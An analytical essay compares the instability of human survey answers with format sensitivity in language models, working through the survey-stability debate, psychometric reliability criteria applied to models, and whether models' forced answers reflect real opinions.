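It is hard to tell these theories apart from two interviews. Suppose 25% of respondents give different answers when a researcher asks the same yes/no question twice. People who guess will differ from themselves half the time, so this could mean that half the respondents are guessing and the rest never waver. It could also mean that everyone has a view and reports it wrongly with some probability $e$. Two answers then differ when exactly one of them is an error:

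$$2e(1-e) = 0.25, \quad \text{so } e \approx 0.146$$

Zaller and Feldman's theory allows leanings of every strength, from people who always say yes to people who are evenly divided. One such spread, with most people near the two ends, also gives 25%. (It is the arcsine distribution, a beta distribution with both parameters equal to one half.)

| | Half guess, half never waver | Everyone errs 14.6% of the time | Leanings of every strength |
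|---|---|---|---|
| Give both answers in two askings | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Give both answers in three askings | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Give both answers in ten askings | 50% | 79% | 65% |
| Split six to four or more evenly in ten askings | 33% | 5% | 18% |

Asking a third time doesn't help distinguish the two theories. If a person says yes with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed result is $2p(1-p)$ in two askings and $3p(1-p)$ in three, so the second figure is always 1.5 times the first. The same problem weakens Converse's test, which used three interviews. On a yes/no question with opinion evenly divided, the error theory predicts, as Converse's does, that people who switched between the first two interviews will be unpredictable in the third, because each has given one correct answer and one mistaken one, and nothing shows which came second. With 25% switching, both theories predict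 a correlation between the second and third answers of zero for people who switched and 0.67 for those who did not.

Asking people the same question four times begins to distinguish the two theories, and asking it ten times distinguishes them clearly. If half the public is guessing, about half will give the same answer every time, and many of the others will split their answers almost evenly. If everyone makes occasional errors, most people will change their answer at least once, but few will come close to an even split.

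Researchers can rarely ask a person the same question ten times, but they can easily do this with a language model, so they can run the test across issues instead of people. A researcher could ask one model a hundred yes/no questions ten times each and see whether it answers some the same way every time and the rest at random, or whether it leans one way on nearly every question with occasional exceptions.

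The percentages in the table assume that the answers are independent, meaning that once we know the respondent's probability of saying yes, knowing one answer doesn't help us predict the next. Repeated samples from an identical prompt in fresh conversations are independent in this sense, but they only measure the model's probabilities for that one wording. A model could answer "yes" all ten times to one version of a question and "no" all ten times to another, so the question needs to take a different form each time it is asked.

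Independence is then much harder to secure, because the same habit can affect many forms at once. A model that avoids the word "no" could say "yes" to ten differently worded questions and appear to have a firm view. If half the questions list the options in reverse order, a model that always picks the first option will split exactly five to five on every issue, whereas random guessing would do that only about a quarter of the time. Exact five-to-five splits on many issues therefore suggest a form effect rather than guessing.

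### Whether averaging reveals real opinions

If people's answers are unstable because of random error, averaging several answers should remove much of the instability. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder made this argument in 2008. When they combined many survey questions from the same broad policy area, people's average positions were far more stable than their answers to single questions. They concluded that stable opinions are widespread, at least at the level of broad policy areas.

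Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, object that averaging reduces random noise from any source, including noise in the opinions themselves. In the worked example, with opinion evenly divided, averaging ten answers raises reliability from 0.5 to 0.91 in all three columns of the table, even where half the respondents are guessing. The guessers' averages cluster around the midpoint, and those of people with real views fall clearly on either side. High reliability shows that the instrument can tell respondents apart, but some of the respondents it reliably places in the middle may have no view at all.

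Freeder and colleagues looked for people whose answers stay unstable even after averaging, comparing respondents by whether they knew which party or candidate stood on which side of an issue. In one American panel, 475 people answered four questions on economic policy in 1972 and again in 1976. Averaging the four answers instead of using one raised the typical correlation between the two years from 0.43 to 0.61. General knowledge of politics made only a modest difference, as Achen would have expected. But the correlation was 0.88 among people who correctly placed the presidential candidates on all four issues in both years, and 0.36 among those who placed them correctly on none.

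Measurement error alone would not explain such a gap, because both groups answered the same questions and the researchers averaged their answers the same way. Across several American and British panels, people had stable views mainly when they knew the parties' positions and agreed with their own party. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

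The figures do not show that knowledge produces stability. People who care about an issue may learn where the parties stand because they already have a firm opinion, and Freeder and colleagues take no position on which comes first. Correlations also rise when a group's opinions are more spread out, even if the noise is the same, though Freeder and colleagues report similar results with other measures of stability.

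Averaging over different questions also changes what the result measures. A person can be reliably left-wing on economic policy in general and still have no settled view on health insurance. GPT-3.5 showed a similar pattern on the Political Compass test. Its overall score stayed in the same quadrant, but its answers to the same proposition often contradicted each other. A stable overall score is some evidence of a general leaning (or of a general answering habit), but little evidence of a stable opinion on any one proposition.

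### Jenke and King: the randomness is in the respondent

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, argue that both sides of the old debate are wrong. They ran 59 surveys, most of which asked respondents to choose between two imaginary candidates or policies described by a list of attributes. The same choice appeared twice, a few minutes apart, with several similar choices in between. Respondents had no time to change their minds for a good reason, and they did not seem to notice the repetition. In an earlier study with the same design, none of 9,472 people mentioned it.

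In the 53 surveys that measured the switching rate, an average of 23% of respondents gave different answers to the two identical questions. Jenke and King compared this with a 1948 study that asked people about their vote twice, a month apart. Because some people dropped out, the 1948 rate could be between 11% and 33%, a range with a midpoint of 22%. The switching rate does not seem to have fallen in the 75 years since, even though questionnaires have improved.

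Several experiments tested whether better questions would make people's answers more stable. Four compared original questions from the American National Election Studies with improved versions, and the improvements didn't significantly change the switching rate in any of them. Others asked the same introductory question before the main question both times, so that the same considerations would be fresh in people's minds. According to Zaller and Feldman's theory, this should have made the answers more stable, but it made almost no difference.

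Bias is different from instability. A loaded word in a question pushes people towards the same answer each time they are asked, so removing it can correct the average without making anyone more consistent. Similarly, a language model's habit of choosing the first option doesn't make it switch answers until someone reorders the options.

Their own explanation is that people are partly random by nature. They call this intrinsic stochasticity and trace it to sources such as noise in the brain, wandering attention and the way people make decisions. To show that it persists even when people know what they should prefer, they told respondents that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice and Candidate B a one in four chance. The respondents then voted for four offices. Choosing A every time gives the best chance of being right, but 45% did not do this. Across eight such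 experiments, no fixed rule explained the choices of about half the respondents.

Many of them seem to have chosen each option in proportion to its probability of being right, which psychologists call probability matching. Someone who believes that A is better with probability 0.75 and chooses this way will answer two identical questions differently 37.5% of the time. Their answers look unstable even though they understand the question and definitely lean towards A.

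Inattention causes some of the randomness, but not all of it. People who spent two seconds on a choice were no more consistent than chance. Switching fell as people took longer and levelled off at about 22% after ten seconds. Switching was 13 percentage points higher among people who said they were very preoccupied before the survey than among those who said they were not preoccupied at all.

Jenke and King make a stronger case against bad wording as the cause of unstable answers than against missing opinions. Their case against missing opinions rests mainly on earlier research, which found that surveys keep producing systematic findings and that attempts to persuade people usually fail. Both would also be true if half the public had firm views and the other half guessed. Their surveys also mostly concern invented candidates, so the 23% may not apply to a long-held view on abortion.

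Jenke and King's evidence on difficulty is also partly consistent with Achen's view. Almost nobody changed their answer about their own gender, but 53% changed their answer to a long question about environmental regulation with a seven-point scale. Some of that difference arises because seven options give people more ways to change their answer. The rest shows that people answer harder questions less consistently. Jenke and King count this as human randomness that the question brings out, but Achen could reasonably have called it measurement error.

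### How people and models compare

Jenke and King also tested a language model, though only to check whether bots had contaminated their data. They had Anthropic's Claude take the same survey while simulating 1,500 respondents who matched the real ones on characteristics such as age, income, party and 2024 vote. The simulated respondents changed their answers much less often than the people did.

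This model is steadier than people when the question stays exactly the same, but models tend to be less steady than people when its form changes. In an older test of nine models, *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024), Tjuatja and colleagues used changes of wording that are known to shift people's answers. The models generally did not shift as people do, but they did react to changes such as typing errors, which had no significant effect on people. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (2025), Li, Papay and Klinger gave people and models the same altered instructions for classifying texts. Both were sensitive to a new set of labels, but misspellings and a reversed order of labels affected people less than models. In the yes/no experiments described earlier, the models' biases were also either larger than people's or in the opposite direction.

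These results make it hard to excuse format sensitivity in models by saying that people have it too. Form can strongly affect people's answers, as the question about communist reporters shows, but there the earlier question gave people a reason to answer differently, which a misspelling or a new position in a list does not. Zaller and Feldman's theory could explain why a model answers differently after a paragraph about fairness, but not why it prefers the letter "B".

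Theories of why people give unstable answers also depend on facts about people that do not hold for language models, most clearly their ignorance of the subject. Converse's guessers had never thought about who should run the power companies, and the unstable respondents in Freeder and colleagues' panels did not know where the candidates stood. A large language model has been trained on a great deal of text about both subjects, so if it has no opinion, unfamiliarity with the question is unlikely to be the reason.

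People may recall an earlier answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which is why panel studies wait months and Jenke and King inserted other questions. A model can likewise copy its earlier answer within a conversation, but in a fresh conversation it has no access to that answer unless the product has a memory feature. Consistency across fresh conversations is therefore better evidence of a stable opinion than consistency within a single one.

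Reliability also depends on differences between respondents, and a single language model is one respondent, even if it is sampled 1,500 times with each prompt describing a different person. A researcher can calculate reliability only by comparing several models, or several issues within one model, and the result depends on which ones are included. If ten models all firmly support free speech, their true positions do not vary, so the question's reliability is close to zero even though every answer is steady.

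The remaining difference is that a person changes between two interviews, while a model's parameters stay the same until the developer replaces them. Jenke and King regard some randomness as inseparable from being alive, but greedy decoding removes the random choice of a model's words. It is therefore unremarkable for an unchanged model to give the same answer to the same prompt a month later, though it would not be for a person.

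## What psychologists require of a stable trait, and how models score

Psychologists need more than the same answer twice to conclude that a person has a trait. They use several checks to find out whether a score describes the respondent or only the test, and researchers now apply many of these checks to language models.

| Criterion | What should stay the same | What failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
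| Test-retest reliability | Respondents' relative scores when they take the same test again soon afterwards | Chance or mood has a large influence on the scores |
| Parallel forms | Scores on two differently worded versions of a test | The score belongs partly to the version |
| Internal consistency | Respondents' relative positions from one item of a test to the next | The items do not measure a single thing |
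| Rank-order stability | The ordering of respondents on a trait, across years or contexts | Differences between respondents do not last |
| Ipsative stability | The ordering of one respondent's own traits or values | The respondent has no lasting priorities |
| Measurement invariance | The relation between the trait and the answers, from one group to another | Scores from the two groups are not comparable |

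Most of these checks compare several respondents with one another. The respondents in a study of people are individual people, but in a study of language models they can be different models, repeated runs of one model, or personas that one model plays. The choice among these can reverse the study's conclusion.

### Repeating the same test

Retest reliability is usually the correlation between respondents' scores on two occasions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, gave 60 young adults several personality questionnaires twice, two weeks apart, and found correlations between 0.72 and 0.93. Single questions are less reliable. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.61 for 49 survey items that 2,058 people answered twice, about four weeks apart. Some of those people will have changed their minds between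 the two surveys, so a human retest figure is a lower bound on reliability, as *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) notes.

Models can pass this test trivially, because at temperature zero they almost always repeat themselves. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives this as one reason why the stability of model "traits" is ambiguous. The same review describes a study in which GPT-3.5's personality scores held steady for about four months and across two versions, yet changed when the prompt assigned it a different character. Retesting is still useful at temperature zero, because rounding differences in the computation and unannounced updates can change a model's answers, according to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025).

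Wang and colleagues report correlations for people and variances over 100 runs for models. These measures are not comparable, so they cannot show that models are less stable than people, as the paper concludes.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) provide a better comparison in *Plausible but Not Valid*. They gave models profiles of real Lithuanian employees, including age, role and sector, and had the models answer questionnaires about work as those people. For the retest, 31 models played the same 30 employees 20 times each. They then calculated an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between personas rather than between repeats of the same persona. It ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The median was 0.87, and 23 of the 31 models reached the published human figure of 0.78.

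This comparison favors the models, because a person who retakes a survey has had time to change jobs or fall out with a manager, while the model reads the same profile each time. Still, the result shows that chance alone is a minor source of variation for most current models, at least when they play a described person.

### Changing the version

Parallel-forms reliability is more relevant to format sensitivity. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) measures it as the share of a model's answers that stay the same when the researchers reword the items, reverse the options or change the punctuation at the end of a sentence. Reversing the options or changing the punctuation has little or no effect on people, so a reliable model should keep nearly all its answers.

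Wang and colleagues rewrote a 60-item personality questionnaire in three ways. One version replaced "I am talkative" with a question about whether "you are talkative" would be an accurate description. Another turned the items into sentences to complete with a word from "never" to "always". People's retest correlations were about as high on the new versions as on the original. GPT-4o's average conscientiousness score, on a scale from 12 to 60, was 55.1 on the original and 48.7 on the sentence-completion version. The variance across 100 runs of the original was only 1.4, so chance cannot explain the drop. The model still scored far above the midpoint of 36 on every version.

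Sentence completion is also not a strictly parallel form. "I always am a person who lacks imagination" is an odd sentence, and someone could reasonably agree that they lack imagination without choosing "always".

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that switching the questionnaire from Lithuanian to English moved the average answer to an item by 0.26 points on the answer scale, about five times as much as running it again unchanged. Scores also changed when five models received the items in 12 small groups instead of all at once, with Llama 4 Maverick's shifting by 1.26 standard deviations. A model that passes the retest can therefore still fail when the version changes. Similarly, in Huang's dilemmas, the question's form mattered far more than repeated sampling.

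### Do the items agree for the right reason?

Internal consistency asks whether respondents who score high on one item of a scale also score high on the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of $k$ standardised items whose average correlation with one another is $\bar r$, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.81. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.70, and the Lithuanian employees' answers gave alphas between 0.72 and 0.93 on the three main questionnaires. Models' answers often give higher alphas than people's. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports alphas of 0.93 to 0.97 for a questionnaire written for models.

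A high alpha can come from a habit of answering, however. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, add a term for such habits to the basic error model from the human survey debate:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$, $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's level of the trait, $b_i$ is their tendency towards one end of the scale regardless of the item's content, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for an item like "I worry about things", where agreement indicates neuroticism, and −1 for a reversed item like "I keep my cool".

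On a five-point scale, a neurotic respondent with $\theta = 4$ and no bias averages 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones. A respondent at the midpoint of the trait, $\theta = 3$, with a bias of +1 averages 4 on both. If the scale has no reversed items, the two respondents are indistinguishable, and the bias makes the items look consistent. If half the items are reversed, the two averages move in opposite directions across respondents who differ in the trait and in the same direction across respondents who differ in bias.

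Meyer and colleagues ran this check on 20,993 people and 56 models. For neuroticism, the correlation between the two averages was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models. They calculate the share of differences between respondents that comes from bias as $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is that correlation, which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Across five personality traits, the share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. The models' alphas reached 0.85 to 0.96 on scales with few or no reversed items, but on balanced scales the average correlation between the models' answers to different items fell to about zero.

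These percentages describe differences between models, so they would be high even if every model had the same strong trait. Meyer and colleagues found that most models scored near the midpoint, which counts against a strong shared trait in their sample. But 46 of the 56 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues' figures suggest that larger models behave differently. In their study, GPT-4o averaged 57 out of 60 on agreeableness and 18 on neuroticism, and DeepSeek's large model averaged 58 and 18. The two small models scored within about six points of the midpoint on both traits. Half the questionnaire's items for each trait are reversed, so a model that tended to agree regardless of content would score near the midpoint. The two large models must therefore have responded to what the items said, but comparing them would show almost no trait differences because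 their scores are so similar.

A model that always picks the more socially desirable answer would score as agreeable and calm without having a separate disposition for each trait. Meyer and colleagues' method would count that tendency as trait rather than bias.

### Models, runs or personas as respondents

The check with reversed items gives the opposite result when the respondents are personas. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found a negative correlation between ordinary and reversed items for all 31 models in their retest, as one expects from people. This may be because the 30 employees played by one model differ on the trait, since their profiles differ, but probably share most of the model's answering habits. In the equation, a bias that is the same for every respondent adds nothing to the differences between them.

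Rank-order stability depends on the same choice. It means that people keep their order on a trait, so that if Jack values tradition more than Jane does, he still does each time they are measured. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 21 models that are now obsolete, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. A model played 60 characters from Tolkien or 50 real people. As each one, it chatted briefly about grammar, chess, poetry, history or jokes, then filled in a questionnaire on ten basic values. The researchers correlated the characters' order on each value after one topic with their order after another.

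No model had a correlation above 0.50, whereas two studies of people found correlations of 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28. The people had years to change and the models had only a change of topic, so a model that scores lower than people is clearly less stable, but a higher score would not show that a model is as stable as a person. The models became less stable in long conversations. The correlation for Mixtral, the most stable model, fell from 0.42 after three messages to 0.15 after 43.

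Kovač and colleagues also measured ipsative stability, which needs only one respondent. They gave each model no persona and tested whether it ranked its own ten values in the same order after different topics. The human figures were 0.66 for the children and 0.59 for the young adults. Many models fell below both, including the chat version of Llama 2 70B at 0.47, but Mixtral reached 0.84. Mixtral therefore did well as a single respondent, although it had failed when it played a set of characters. Its ipsative stability also remained high in long conversations while it played characters. The characters' values had drifted towards a common ranking, so each character's priorities were steady but differed little from the others'.

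Models look much more stable in more recent work with personas. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) had seven models play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms and fill in a symptom questionnaire. The assigned persona accounted for 92.3% of the variation in scores, unexplained variation between conversations for 6.8%, the wording of the persona prompt for 0.5% and the choice of model for 0.3%.

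Much of the difference from the Tolkien experiment probably comes from the personas. On a 36-point scale, the low, moderate and high groups averaged 1, 19 and 29, so their order could hardly change. The prompts also described the kind of symptoms the questionnaire covered, whereas a model told only to be Gandalf has to infer how much Gandalf values security.

The figure for wording is probably also too low. The moderate persona scored 15.1 with one style of prompt and 21.1 with another, but the high persona scored slightly higher with the first style. The statistical model included only wording effects that were the same for every persona, so it counted most of this effect as unexplained variation.

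Retest figures are usually high when whole models are treated as respondents, because models' default answers differ so much. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), the scores of models without a persona covered nearly the full range of a symptom questionnaire. The questionnaire written for models had correlations of at least 0.965 between runs when its 25 models were the respondents.

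Repeated runs of one model still amount to a single respondent, so studies that report a reliability for one model usually compare its answers across items instead. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), for example, calculates

$$\text{ICC}(3,1) = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (k-1)\,MS_E}$$

over $k = 5$ runs, where $MS_R$ reflects how much the items or traits differ from one another and $MS_E$ how much the runs disagree about them. Although the result is labelled repeated-run reliability, it measures ipsative stability. It can be high simply because nearly every respondent would agree with some items and reject others.

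### Whether a human questionnaire measures the same thing in a model

A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of a trait have the same expected score regardless of which group they belong to. Psychologists check this before comparing countries that used different translations of a questionnaire. There is no single human result for models to match, because the same test can be invariant across one pair of groups and not another.

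The results for models are discouraging. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires written for people, on subjects such as personality, values, empathy and well-being. If these measured separate traits, a model's score on one should do little to predict its score on an unrelated one. But one underlying dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models, and scores on 32 of the 45 questionnaires correlated with it at more than 0.5 in absolute value.

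This dimension seems to reflect partly how readily a model attributes feelings and bodily sensations to itself, and partly how socially desirable its answers are. A low empathy score may therefore mean only that the model avoids claiming to feel anything. This interpretation is incomplete, because human ratings of the items' content explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items related to the dimension.

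This problem may affect political opinion items less, because a respondent doesn't need a body or feelings to agree that "Taxes are too high". In the same study, the extent to which an item expressed a belief or judgement was almost unrelated to the dimension (correlation −0.05), although the raters did not agree well about which items expressed one.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried a standard test of invariance between their models and the employees, but the calculations did not converge reliably, so they used a looser check and compared which items tended to go together. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, 10 of 37 models resembled the employees no more closely than expected by chance, which they estimated by shuffling the items.

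### Single acts and averages

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel challenged trait theories by arguing that behaviour depends mainly on the situation. A child who cheats on a test may be honest about money, so a general trait of honesty would predict little. Defenders of traits replied that one act is a poor sample of a person's behaviour, and that averages of behaviour over many situations are much more stable.

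Both sides can be right, as a standard formula shows. If behaviour in any two situations correlates at $r$, then the average over $n$ situations correlates with the average over another $n$ similar situations at

$$r_n = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

If single acts in different situations correlate at $r = 0.2$, one act poorly predicts the next, but two averages, each over 20 situations, correlate at 0.83. William Fleeson later described a trait as a distribution of momentary states. An extravert is sometimes quiet, but how often and how strongly the person is outgoing stays stable.

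This means that a model whose answers change with the situation may still have a stable disposition, and that a questionnaire given in one neutral setting samples only one situation, however many items it has.

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how situations affect the personality scores of four models and two agent systems, collecting 39,240 scores in all. They told each one that it was in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had just gone through one of six life events, such as a marriage or a job loss. Without a situation, scores barely changed across five trials. After "divorce", GPT-4o-mini's neuroticism rose by 11.6 points and its extraversion fell by 10.3, on scales with a maximum of 60. In AutoGen, an agent system running on the same model, conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points in several places.

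The averages that Yu and colleagues report do not support their conclusion that life events change models' personalities far more than people's. For divorce, the average change is 6.27 for Gemini and 0.07 for Claude, although they describe Claude's scores on several traits moving by 12 points or more. They themselves call the comparison with people qualitative.

The human benchmark is also wrong, because studies of life events follow people who really got divorced, while the models were only told that they had. A fairer comparison would ask people to answer *as if* they had just divorced, and many would probably report feeling much worse. The large shifts may therefore show that a model can follow an instruction about whom to portray. To test for a trait in Fleeson's sense, researchers would have to average each model's scores over many ordinary situations and check whether the averages stayed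 about the same in a new set.

### Estimating what another instrument would have shown

Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, treats the choice of instrument the way the formula above treats the choice of situation. Any study uses only a few of the instruments it could have used. By giving several to the same respondents, researchers can estimate how much the result depends on which instruments they chose.

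*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) applied this to models' apparent preferences about 15 outcomes for themselves, such as shutdown, repetitive work and human oversight. It tested eight models on these outcomes with five instruments, five times each. In one instrument, the model chose between two outcomes, and in another it predicted its own choice. Two others offered points together with a penalty that rose step by step, described in numbers or in words, and recorded when the model stopped taking the points. In the last, the model gave an exchange rate between outcomes.

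Three models gave too few usable answers. Hermes 3 often ran out of space, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18% of the questions and answered zero to every scorable exchange-rate item, and some of Llama 3.1 70B's scores were missing. The analysis covers the other five: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Hung put all scores on a common scale and divided their variance as follows.

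| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Ranking of outcomes that all models and instruments share | 0.1883 |
| A model's own departures from that ranking, on every instrument | 0.0279 |
| Changes an instrument makes to every model's ranking | 0.3124 |
| Changes an instrument makes to one model's ranking | 0.1963 |
| Differences between repeats | 0.3279 |

The second and fourth rows measure how one model's ranking differs from another's. The fourth makes up 87.6% of their total (0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279)), so most of what looked specific to a model appeared only on particular instruments. In simulated data with no instrument effect, the same calculation gave 28% on average and never more than 44%.

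The generalisability coefficient estimates how well the results would hold up with a new set of instruments and repeats. With $n_i$ instruments and $n_r$ repeats it is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{instrument}}}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{n_i n_r}} = \frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + \dfrac{0.1963}{5} + \dfrac{0.3279}{25}} \approx 0.348$$

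where the three variances come from the second, fourth and fifth rows. A common standard for decisions about individual cases is 0.80. To reach it, the signal of 0.0279 must be four times the noise, so the noise can be at most about 0.0070. With five repeats, one instrument contributes 0.1963 + 0.3279/5, or about 0.262, and averaging over $n_i$ instruments divides this by $n_i$. The answer is 0.262 / 0.0070, or about 37.5 before rounding, so a study would need 38 instruments. Asking more often helps much less. Ten repeats instead of five would raise the coefficient only to 0.378, while ten instruments instead of five would raise it to 0.516.

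Hung describes 0.348 as the figure for the ranking a model gives the outcomes, but the formula counts only departures from the shared ranking as signal. The figure therefore concerns rank-order stability, which bears on whether GPT-5.6 Sol minds shutdown more than other models do. Whether it minds shutdown more than repetitive work is a question of ipsative stability, which depends on its whole ranking, including the part it shares with other models. If the shared ranking is counted as signal and the third row as noise, Hung's variances give a coefficient of about 0.65 with five instruments, and about 11 instruments would be enough for 0.80.

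The estimates are also rough. Hung did the work alone in a short research sprint, and the final analysis rests on five models. The 87.6% figure stayed between 78% and 93% when any one model or instrument was left out, so it doesn't depend on a single model or instrument. Four outcomes, including memory between conversations, had coefficients of zero, and human oversight had the highest, at 0.894, but each coefficient depends on differences among the same five models. A zero means that the instruments did not distinguish the models on that outcome, which would also happen if all five had the same firm preference.

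The result also may not extend to political opinions, which could be more or less stable across instruments than these preferences. Training data contains much more about taxation and abortion than about whether a language model should mind losing its memory, and developers may have trained models specifically on how to discuss themselves.

The calculation of 38 also assumes that the instruments are interchangeable measures of one thing. The choice between outcomes and the prediction of that choice ranked the outcomes almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, so the study had fewer than five independent instruments. The direct choice had correlations of 0.01 and −0.29 with the two points tasks. Part of that disagreement could be an error in how one of the points tasks was oriented, which Hung checked for but could not rule out. But a direct choice shows which outcome a model favours,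 while a points task also depends on how seriously the model takes the instruction to collect points. If the two kinds of task measure different preferences, averaging 38 such instruments would give a reliable figure for a mixture of the two.

The two points tasks differ mainly in whether they describe the cost in numbers or in words, which is almost purely a change of form. Their rankings correlated at 0.86. Because this correlation averages over all the models, it shows that the ranking they share stayed largely the same, but not whether the differences between models did.

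## The reading that models have no opinions

Hung's instruments mostly disagreed about what sets one model's preferences apart from another's. One possible explanation is that the models have no preferences for an instrument to find. Applied to opinions, the argument goes like this:

1. If a respondent has an opinion on an issue, their answer survives changes that leave the question the same.
2. Language models' answers often do not survive such changes.
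3. So the answers come from the form of the question, and there is no opinion behind them.

This argument is about behaviour. Some people instead deny that models have opinions on the grounds that opinions are mental states and a language model has no mind. Format sensitivity is not evidence for or against that objection, which would stand even if a model answered every version of a question identically. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) suggests avoiding the dispute by using "generalised" attitudes, which do not require a mind. A thermostat, for example, represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal. A model could be for or against rent control in a similarly minimal sense, but the numbered argument, if correct, would rule out even that kind of opinion.

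### Strong and weak versions

The strong version of the conclusion, that models have no opinions on anything, is stated more often by its opponents than by its supporters. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025), for example, says that many people assume AI systems lack values in any meaningful sense, and sets out to show otherwise.

Khan and colleagues come closest to defending the strong version. They conclude that models' outputs are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms" and do not reveal stable internal preferences. But they accept that models' preferences may be stable in some circumstances, and they warn against reading their work as proof that tests of cultural alignment are fundamentally invalid. A constructed response can also still express an opinion. Zaller and Feldman think people construct their survey answers too, from reasons they hold.

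Röttger and colleagues defend a weaker version of this reading. They recommend "local rather than global claims", so a researcher who has studied how a model writes opinion pieces should draw conclusions only about its opinion pieces. This is compatible with a model reliably favouring one side within a particular use.

The evidence for the strong version also depends on which changes leave the question the same. Khan and colleagues had models rate cover letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. For letters expressing a long-term or short-term outlook, the average ratings varied by 0.37 between roles and by 0.07 between answer scales of different lengths. The researchers chose the three roles assuming that they should not lead to different views of a letter. But a hiring manager may care more than a career coach about whether the applicant will stay in the job, so the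 variation between roles, though larger, is weaker evidence of format sensitivity than the variation between scales.

### Models that decline to take a side

The most direct evidence for the no-opinion reading is that models have often produced disclaimers that they have no opinions. When Röttger and colleagues did not force a choice, nearly all the unusable answers they examined contained such a disclaimer. They argue that a choice a model makes only when forced is a poor basis for conclusions about the model. On this view, the forced model is like Converse's respondents, who had no opinion but answered out of politeness.

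*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' taste in films, gives the opposite interpretation. It argues that developers train models to avoid value judgements, and that a forced choice gets past this training and exposes leanings that would otherwise stay hidden.

A model trained to write "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" will write it whether or not its other answers favour one side, so the disclaimer doesn't show which interpretation is right. A better test is whether the forced answers stay the same when the form changes, and on many propositions they did.

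Newer models also disclaim opinions less. *MillStone* (2025) tested five models on 107 controversial issues and four more on the ten most disputed, running each of six neutral prompts 15 times. Most models rarely refused to take a side. The exception was Claude Opus 4, which refused more than 30% of the time on 19 issues.

On 21 issues, nearly all the models' answers supported the same side, which is hard to reconcile with the strong version of this reading. Part of this agreement may come from a general tendency to agree, because every model took the "pro" side more often than the "con" side, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 78.8% of its answers. But that tendency would not explain why Claude Opus 4 was the only model strongly against school uniforms, or why Gemini 2.0 Flash opposed tenure for teachers.

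### When a model can say it is indifferent

Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes and found that the choices of larger models fitted a consistent ranking. They reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Khan and colleagues suspected that this ranking of lives appeared because the model had no way to indicate that it valued them equally.

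To find out, they compared every pair of the same 11 countries in both orders, for a total of 110 comparisons. They gave GPT-4o each comparison three times at a temperature of 1. They used two answer scales, a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle and a four-point scale without a midpoint. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them for each country, so that a score of 0.50 meant no preference for or against its people.

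With the four-point scale, some countries scored higher than others, much as in the original study. With the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50.

This is good evidence that GPT-4o has no firm ranking of lives by nationality, but much weaker evidence that it has no opinions. GPT-4o gave the same answer whichever countries it compared and whichever came first, so its answer was very stable. The claim that all lives are worth the same regardless of nationality is also an opinion, and a common one. OpenAI may well have trained the model to express this opinion, but the model would still have a disposition to express it.

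The results on the four-point scale are harder to explain. Because the researchers asked about each pair in both orders, a fixed preference for the first option would have cancelled out and left every country near 0.50. The remaining differences therefore seem related to the countries. GPT-4o may have a weak leaning that doesn't show when it can answer that the lives are equal, or the country names may have associations that affect its choice only when nothing else determines it. The experiment covered one model and cannot distinguish these explanations. It also used a different calculation from the exchange rates between lives in Mazeika and colleagues' work, so it reproduced their finding of unequal values but not the size of the differences.

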